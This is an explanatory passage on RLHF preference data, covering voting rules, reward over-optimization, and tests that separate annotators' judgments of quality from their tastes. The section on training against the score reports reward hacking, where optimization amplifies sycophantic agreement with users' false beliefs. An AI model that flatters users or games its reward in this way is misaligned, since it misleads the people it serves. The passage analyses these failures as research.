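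Borda counts also ignore how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from richer families. The majority would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. To add some numbers, suppose the information wastes the time of 80 richer students, a loss of 1 unit each, and benefits 20 poorer students by 20 units each. Including it would bring an average benefit of 3.2 units per student, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

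Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The votes would be the same if the poorer students gained only 1 unit each. Standard reward learning gets the order right when the differences between people act like noise with the same distribution for every response, but that condition fails here because Pell Grants matter far more to some students than to others. They also point out that giving more weight to strong feelings can let people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

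The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the sixty annotators who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's wins would fall from 140 to 80 and A would come first with 120.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. They trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested them on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful responses. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that produced ranges did so 13% of the time when the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The ranges are useful for detecting disagreement, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

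### Voting rules and single labels

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. One of its standards for voting rules is Condorcet consistency, which requires that an option come first if it beats every other option in a majority vote. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the reward model in the example violates this standard by not ranking A first.

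Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work well in practice if they violate so many such standards. They answer that most datasets have only one label per pair, so each pair has a result of 1 to 0. They show that under this condition, any response that beats all the others gets the highest score. Where there are several labels per pair, they recommend training on the majority verdict, which restores Condorcet consistency. In the example, this would put A first.

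The result for single labels is correct but only partly reassuring, because the "majority" for each pair is one person. Suppose we draw a different annotator at random for each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, since 40% of annotators prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. In the remaining 24% of cases, the results form a cycle. The reward model would correctly identify any winner in its data, but that winner would be B more often than A. A network that learns from thousands of similar prompts would also average over many annotators, which should bring it back toward the Borda count.

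Xiao and colleagues propose another criterion that suits language models better than elections do. A language model can respond differently each time, so it could give responses in proportions that reflect each group's preferences. They show that standard reward learning fails to do this when groups disagree.

Choice modelers routinely account for differences in taste. They use mixed logit to estimate how tastes vary, and they try to survey the people whose choices they want to predict, as McFadden's team did with Bay Area commuters. But the InstructGPT researchers selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. Community Alignment is an exception, but most reward models don't represent differences in taste, and their annotators aren't drawn from the people who will use the model.

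### Training against the score

A company that uses conjoint analysis to design a coffee machine will eventually find out from sales whether the scores were wrong. Reward scores have a more direct effect, because the language model is trained to make its scores as high as possible. Rawat describes a similar difference between economics, an "inference culture" that tries to understand the world, and reinforcement learning, a "control culture" that tries to act in it. An error that would make a forecast slightly worse can do much more damage when an algorithm searches for responses whose scores it inflates.

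Suppose a user states a false belief, and 10% of the original model's responses agree with it. Annotators slightly favor agreement, choosing it over a correction 60% of the time, which makes a score gap of 0.41. For simplicity, all agreeing responses get the same score, and all corrections get the same lower score. Developers subtract a penalty with weight β when the model moves away from its original behavior. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, 14% of responses agree with the false belief if β is 1, 86% if β is 0.1, and 99.7% if β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. If annotators had chosen corrections 60% of the time, training with β at 0.05 would have almost eliminated the false agreement.

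A score can also favor accurate responses on average and still lead training to make false ones more common. Suppose that half of the original responses agree with the false belief and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing responses score 0, but the remaining tenth are unusually persuasive and score 2. Corrections therefore average 1, and agreeing responses average 0.2. With β at 1, training reduces the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 38%. With β at 0.2, it increases the share to 94%, because stronger optimization concentrates probability on the few highest-scoring responses.

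This is an example of over-optimization, in which further training keeps raising the score but makes the responses worse by the standard the score was supposed to track. Fein and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give each response a weight that grows exponentially with its score. They prove a general condition for sycophancy: training increases false agreement if agreeing responses have a higher average weight than corrections. They derive a similar condition for best-of-N sampling, where the danger grows with the number of responses to choose from.

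Experiments suggest that the effect is real but varies a lot. When Sharma and colleagues trained a model against Claude 2's preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased. But when they used the same preference model to choose the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. In another test, they used it to choose the best of 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against language-model judges whose criteria emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was only about 3 percentage points higher than with criteria that played those values down. Real training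 stops well short of the mathematical limit, and it has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with.

Developers can learn from users' complaints after a language model is released, but a market test mostly identifies products that people don't want. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering chatbot may sell very well.

### Expected score and the chance of winning

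Developers who train against a score also have to decide what to maximize. Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average score, but another natural goal is to maximize the probability that people prefer the model's response to an alternative. Munos and colleagues show that these goals can conflict even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and there is no bias.

Their example has three responses, P, Q and R, with worths of 1, 9 and 2. The scores are the natural logarithms of the worths, 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Q beats P 90% of the time and R 82% of the time, and R beats P 67% of the time. If the language model can always give Q, it should do so under either goal.

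Suppose the model can't give Q without also giving P twice as often. It could give P two thirds of the time and Q one third, for an average score of 2.20/3, or 0.73, or it could always give R, for a score of 0.69. The mixture has the higher average score, but R wins 50/99, or 50.5%, of comparisons against it. Two thirds of those comparisons are with P, and R wins 67% of them. The other third are with Q, and R wins 18%.

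That margin is tiny, but it can be larger. If P, Q and R have worths of 1, 1,100 and 10, the mixture's average score is 2.33 and R's is 2.30, yet people prefer R 61% of the time. Raising Q's worth from 9 to 1,100 more than triples its score but only raises its chance of beating P from 90% to 99.9%. The mixture's average score therefore keeps rising as Q gets stronger, even when Q already wins nearly every comparison.

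The restriction on Q looks artificial, but Munos and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can have a similar effect, because it also stops training from choosing freely among responses.

One proposed method drops the single score. A network takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer, and the goal of training is a language model that no alternative would beat more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. If three equally large groups have preferences that form a cycle, the resulting model gives each of the three responses a third of the time. A reward model would give the three responses equal scores, and if one group were slightly larger, training only to maximize the score would lead to a single response for everyone.

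Maximizing the average score makes sense if a gap of 2 is worth twice as much to users as a gap of 1. Comparisons alone can't establish this, because the gaps are log-odds, which measure how lopsided the choices were. Maximizing the chance of winning avoids the assumption, but it gives weak and strong preferences the same weight, so the Pell Grant information would still lose by 80 to 20.

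## How data can tell judged quality from taste

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the same question and 70 choose A. The log-odds are log(70/30), so A's score is 0.85 higher than B's. As in the beer example, we can't tell from one choice per annotator whether each of them would choose A 70% of the time, or whether 70 would always choose A and the other 30 always B.

Asking everyone a second time would distinguish these cases. An annotator who wavers picks A twice with probability 0.49 and B twice with probability 0.09, so she repeats her first choice 58% of the time. An annotator with a settled choice always repeats it. The difference is clearest among the 30 people who first chose B, of whom about 21 will switch to A if everyone wavers and none will if their choices are settled.

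Real annotators probably fall in between. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators lean towards A, 25 lean towards B, and each follows their leaning 90% of the time. A still wins 70% of the comparisons, but annotators now repeat their choice 82% of the time, and 70% of those who first chose B choose it again.

Repeating a comparison shows how settled a person's choice is, but not whether the choice is about quality. Thirty people who choose B both times may like its style, or they may all believe the same false claim in it. Even if all 100 people chose A twice, they could all be making the same mistake. An annotator who changes her mind may have corrected a mistake or may just be in a different mood. Food scientists and examiners have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers.

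### Separate questions for tasters

Food companies ask a small panel of trained tasters which of two lemonades is sweeter (a difference test) and a larger sample of ordinary customers which one they like (a preference test). Suppose the panel picks the lemonade with more sugar 90% of the time and the customers split evenly. The score gap is 2.20 in the difference test and 0 in the preference test. The results don't conflict, because extra sugar can be easy to taste without making a drink more popular.

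The two tests also have slightly different thresholds for significance. If the company knows which lemonade has more sugar, only correct answers count as evidence that people can taste the difference, and 20 correct answers out of 30 are enough at the usual 5% level. People could prefer either lemonade, so one of them needs 21 votes out of 30 to show a preference at the same level.

Companies usually keep trained tasters out of preference tests because someone who has learned to concentrate on sweetness and ignore her own enjoyment no longer drinks lemonade as a customer does. Developers of reward models, by contrast, often screen and train annotators and then use the annotators' preferences in place of users' preferences.

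### Ranking essays by comparison

Examiners can rank essays by comparative judgement, which means comparing them in pairs. *Scale Separation Reliability* describes judges deciding which of two pieces of work is better on the competence being assessed. This is a question about quality, like the one Hevner asked about handwriting, but there is no physical measure of a good essay.

Researchers check whether the resulting scores are reliable by asking how much of their spread is more than noise. If *V* is the variance of the estimated scores and *E* is the average squared standard error, then

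$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V - E}{V}$$

A variance of 2 and an average squared error of 0.4 give a reliability of 0.8. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, up from the usual 0.7. They analyzed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Since each comparison involves two essays, 100 essays would need about 500 comparisons. In reward modeling data, most responses appear in only one comparison.

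Examiners also calculate a misfit statistic for each judge. They subtract the model's predicted probability from each result, square the difference, add up the squares, and divide by the total expected under the model. A typical judge scores about 1. Suppose a judge compares 20 pairs in which the stronger essay has a predicted 90% chance of winning. She would be expected to choose the weaker essay about twice. If she does so six times, her misfit is 5.0/1.8, or 2.8.

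An exam board might retrain this judge or discard her judgments. She may have been careless, or she may have a different idea of good writing. Showing her the same pairs again would help to tell which, because a careless judge would contradict herself more often than one who was applying a different standard. The repeated judgments would not show whose standard was right.

Reliability can also look much higher than it is. Some systems use adaptive pairing, which matches essays with similar scores so that each comparison gives more information. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that this can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

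For example, suppose judges compare 64 equally good essays by tossing coins, and each round pairs essays with the same number of wins. After six rounds, exactly one essay has won every time, and each of its opponents had won all of its own earlier comparisons. The model treats these as wins over stronger and stronger opponents, so it gives the lucky essay a very high score. This widens the spread of scores, and the formula counts much of that spread as real.

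Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better than the adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), concerns about inflation led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and the largest platform to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

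The examiner's marks are an external criterion. The mark for a different essay by the same pupil is particularly useful because it can't reflect the merits of the essay the judges compared. But if the examiner and the judges favor the same style, a pupil who writes in that style will do well on both essays.

Researchers still dispute whether comparative judgement measures what it should. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, object that its use has spread to high-stakes tests despite relatively little research. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply by summarizing a decade of their group's findings on its validity and reliability. The dispute is about what agreement among judges proves, a question that also arises when judges compare chatbot responses.

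### Predictions for chatbot responses

The table lists six tests for comparisons of responses. For each test, it gives the result to expect if annotators are judging a common quality and the result to expect if they are reporting their own tastes. These predictions describe simple cases, and a real choice can mix judgment and taste.

| Test | Judging a common quality | Reporting a taste |
|---|---|---|
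| Ask the same person again | People in the minority tend to switch to the majority's choice | People with settled tastes repeat their choice, even in the minority |
| Change the question | "Which is better?" and "Which do you like?" get similar answers | The answers can differ widely |
| Give more time or use experts | People move towards the same answer | People may become surer, but needn't agree |
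| Check the facts | People change their choice when they learn of an error | Facts unrelated to their taste make no difference |
| Look at annotators' backgrounds | Background matters mainly through knowledge and skill | Background can predict which response a person likes |
| Look for cycles | Pooled choices form a consistent ranking | Pooled choices can form a cycle if tastes differ |

### Repeated choices

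*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people repeat their choices. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and said which answer they would prefer to receive. One answer in each pair used stored information about the person, and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.

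If all pairs are equally hard and we ignore ties, someone who repeats her choice 68% of the time picks her usual favorite about 80% of the time. Participants were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The participants were choosing chatbot answers for themselves, which is about as close to pure taste as such comparisons get. Still, about a third of their preferences didn't repeat. So an unstable choice doesn't show that someone was judging quality and got it wrong. Because each person judged different pairs, the study can't show whether people in a minority would have switched to the majority's choice.

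Some answers may not reflect any opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. In 44 of these, the prompt and response were exactly the same. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

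Social scientists call such an answer, given without a real opinion, a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues put 25 of the 44 cases in this category, partly by asking whether the content gave anyone a plausible reason for a preference. The share therefore depends on their judgment. Even so, the "Hello" scores are hard to explain as an estimate of quality or a report of taste.

People may be more consistent when they judge a more specific property. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every rating was within one point of the original. This only suggests greater consistency, because it is easier to repeat a rating to within one point than to choose the same winner twice.

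*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone else switches their choice. Fifty participants compared chatbot responses and then explained their choices on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the switch 91% of the time, and many wrote justifications for the response they had rejected.

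This experiment is weaker evidence of instability than the repeated choices. The participants could no longer see both responses, and they may have trusted the page more than their memory. They might have made the same choice if they had compared the pair again. But the experiment does show that a written explanation doesn't prove a choice was settled.

The usual accuracy figures may also fail to reveal unstable choices. When Wu trained reward models with 10% of the labels randomly reversed, their accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. To learn how often annotators contradict themselves, developers need to give them the same comparisons again.

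### Why annotators disagree

Most datasets have no repeated choices, but some have choices from several people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of 12,000. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

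The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause. These are the main ones:

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
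| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref's annotators also often disagreed about whether or how a chatbot should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal taste rather than annotators' errors.

The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the annotators to choose again. Suppose nobody has lasting tastes and everyone independently picks the better response 88% of the time. Ignoring ties, four annotators would still disagree on about 40% of pairs, close to the 39% in MultiPref. Those pairs could easily differ in length too, since most pairs do.

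Still, not all disagreement is error. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable interpretations, and people might disagree about which is better even after a longer look.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models produced similar score gaps for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's. Models that predicted a range of rewards were better at identifying the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

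High agreement between judges doesn't show that they are judging quality, because people can also share a taste, such as preferring the taste of chocolate to that of chalk. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators assigned one of four labels to each of 100 comparisons, and all chose the same label for 70. The paper concludes that, given the annotators' instructions, the task is "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste", but the agreement shows only that the annotators applied the instructions similarly.

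Researchers can also raise agreement by removing answers that disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) kept the three most similar choices for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. This raised agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, from 0.49 to 0.84. Dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.88. Such filtering is a sensible way to remove careless answers if people are judging a common quality, but if they aren't, it removes the evidence that they wanted different things.

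### Changing the question

HelpSteer2 also contains both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which of the two responses was better and by how much. If the ratings and preferences measure one underlying quality, the difference in ratings should closely match the preference.

Wang and colleagues report that preferences mostly follow differences in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. About 93% of the strongest preferences went with a difference of 3 or 4 points. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

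In early experiments, the researchers found that Bradley–Terry reward models trained on preferences converted from ratings did worse than those trained on preferences collected directly, but they give no figures. They suggest that rating responses one at a time creates different expectations than comparing them does.

A simpler explanation for the ties may be that a five-point scale is coarse, so two responses that both get a 3 can still differ in quality. The correlation may be high partly because people who had just rated two responses wanted their preference to match their ratings. So the data neither show nor rule out that ratings and preferences measure different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that other researchers have found preferences that conflict between types of feedback.

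The wording of a question can also change what people choose. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants who were asked "Which path do you prefer?" chose differently from those who were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing what people believed about a self-driving car's abilities changed which driving videos they preferred. A preference can therefore depend on a belief that may be false.

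Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset of people's scores for how harmful requests to a chatbot are. They picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing. Someone who doesn't understand the technical terms can miss the danger, so this looks more like a mistake than a difference in taste.

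Less consistent people also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency may bias the average rather than cancel out. But part of this pattern could come from how inconsistency is measured, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The closest equivalent of the two lemonade tests would ask one group which chatbot answer was more accurate and another group which they would rather receive. None of these experiments did this. The groups would need to be separate, as they are in sensory science, because Hosking and colleagues found that a bad overall impression affected people's judgments of accuracy.

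Annotators can interpret even identical wording differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, although they might agree completely if asked which answer was more informative. Interviews could reveal this, but repeating the comparisons couldn't, because each annotator could repeat their own choices perfectly.

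### More time or expertise

If there is a common quality to judge, experts should recognize it better and agree more with one another. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of responses, including questions about mathematics and logic. Highly educated annotators with special training made the same choice as the language model GPT-4 in 64% of cases, compared with 44% for annotators from the general public. Annotators could also call the responses equal, so random choices would match GPT-4's about a third of the time.

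The difference is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4 is a poor standard of quality. The trained annotators may have been right more often, or their training may have taught them to prefer the kinds of answers GPT-4 picks. A stronger test would use questions with verified answers.

The survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback reports a similar problem in an early project. When researchers chose among four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with hired annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers knew better than anyone what they wanted, but that didn't make them experts on what users need.

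Neither comparison isolates the effect of time. To do that, researchers could ask the same people to choose after one minute and again after half an hour, with permission to look things up. A second group should choose twice without the extra time, because some people would change their minds anyway. If more time moves people towards one answer, they were probably trying to find the better response. That answer could still be wrong, for example if they all read the same misleading website.

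### Checked facts

The best external criterion for many responses is whether their claims are true. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which annotators' ratings of correctness almost perfectly matched their ratings of overall quality. This could mean that people care most about correctness, or that they assume a good response is correct. So someone other than the annotator has to check the facts.

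One of Wu's participants compared two responses to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the one that connected the name with the planet Venus, but the next page showed the other, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised that response as "specific and accurate", so this person's accuracy rating would not have been an independent check.

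Researchers could take a good response, make one fact in it false, and ask people to choose between the two versions. Since the versions are otherwise the same, any preference for the false one would be hard to explain as a taste for its tone or length. The test would show how often people notice errors, but not how much weight they give to accuracy when responses also differ in style.

A second experiment could measure that weight. If a fact-checker finds a false claim in B and none in A, the researchers can tell the 30 people who chose B about the claim and ask them to choose again. If 24 switch to A, most of the original support for B probably came from a mistake by the choosers' own standards. The other six may like B enough to accept the error, or may not believe the fact-checker.

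Some people might switch only because they think the researchers want them to. To allow for this, the researchers could tell another group about a trivial flaw in B, such as a missing comma. If ten people in that group also switched, the false claim would account for roughly 14 of the 24 changes.

### Annotators' backgrounds

People's backgrounds could help explain stable disagreements. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that judgments of offensive language and social acceptability vary with personal background and identity. If younger annotators repeatedly choose jokes and older annotators repeatedly choose plain answers, a single score hides two tastes. But background can also predict who makes mistakes. Doctors would probably choose different answers about blood thinners than other people would, because doctors know more about these drugs.

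Researchers could combine the tests to separate these explanations. If doctors and patients still disagree after the patients learn the facts, they probably want different things from an answer. If the disagreement disappears, the patients were probably missing information.

Background seems to be much less useful for finding inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral variables explained little or none of the variation in people's inconsistency, so developers who want consistent annotators would have to measure consistency directly. This result doesn't show whether the same variables predict which responses people choose.

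*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a model on some participants' choices and tested it on other participants, using 291 pairs in which one answer was "much better". The model predicted 72.8% of the new participants' choices, so people's preferences must have had something in common. When people judged such pairs again, they repeated their choice 74% of the time. Someone with that repeat rate picks her usual favorite about 85% of the time, so a model that knew everyone's favorites could predict about 85% of choices. Some of the gap between 72.8% and 85% could come from personal taste and some from weaknesses in the model.

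### Testing for cycles

A single score per response implies that choices are transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Statisticians call this weak stochastic transitivity. Psychologists have reported cycles in people's choices, which violate this condition, since a 1969 paper by Amos Tversky.

Most tests assume that choices are transitive and look for strong evidence against this. With little data, they usually find none, which is a poor reason to believe that the ranking is consistent. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that instead assumes choices are not transitive and requires strong evidence to reject that assumption.

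For three items, there are two possible cycles. In one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the other runs in the opposite direction. The analyst finds the results that contradict each cycle. If an item's share of the wins in such a comparison is *x* and there were *n* choices, the evidence from that result is

$$D = 2n\big[x\ln(2x) + (1-x)\ln(2(1-x))\big]$$

The evidence from a pair is zero for an even split and grows as the result becomes more lopsided. For three items, the analyst adds up the evidence against each of the two possible cycles and keeps the smaller total. With more than three items, the analyst repeats this for every set of three and keeps the smallest total. If that total exceeds about 4.23, the test accepts transitivity at the 5% level.

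In the first worked example, A beat B 73 times in 100, B beat C 73 times and A beat C 88 times. Only A's wins over C contradict the first cycle, with evidence of 65. A's wins over B and B's wins over C contradict the other cycle, with evidence of 22 each. Their sum, 44, is the smaller total, so the test easily accepts transitivity.

The chess example with players X, Y and Z is harder. X beat both opponents 55 times in 100, and Y beat Z 95 times. The results are transitive, but only X's narrow lead over Z counts against one of the cycles, and it gives evidence of just 1.0. At the same percentages, each pair would need to play more than 420 games to pass the test.

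Toyoda evaluated the test on simulated data, with 3, 10 or 15 items and between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair. In the hardest cases without transitivity, the test wrongly accepted transitivity about 5% of the time, as intended. It recognized true transitivity more often with more data and larger differences between items. The simulations don't show whether human judgments of chatbot responses are transitive.

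Ordinary reward modeling datasets have too few choices per pair for this test. MultiPref contains about 40,000 choices but only four for each pair of responses, and Toyoda leaves uneven and incomplete sets of comparisons for future research. A small dedicated study would be affordable, though. Suppose 100 people compared each pair among three responses to one prompt, and they preferred A to B by 60 to 40, B to C by 60 to 40 and A to C by 70 to 30. The smaller total would be about 8, and the test would accept transitivity.

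If the responses passed Toyoda's test, that would support using one ranking for them, but the ranking could still come from a shared taste. If the choices formed a cycle instead, the researchers would need each person's answers to all three pairs to explain it. They could ask the same 100 people to judge every pair, but Toyoda's test assumes independent comparisons and would need adjusting.
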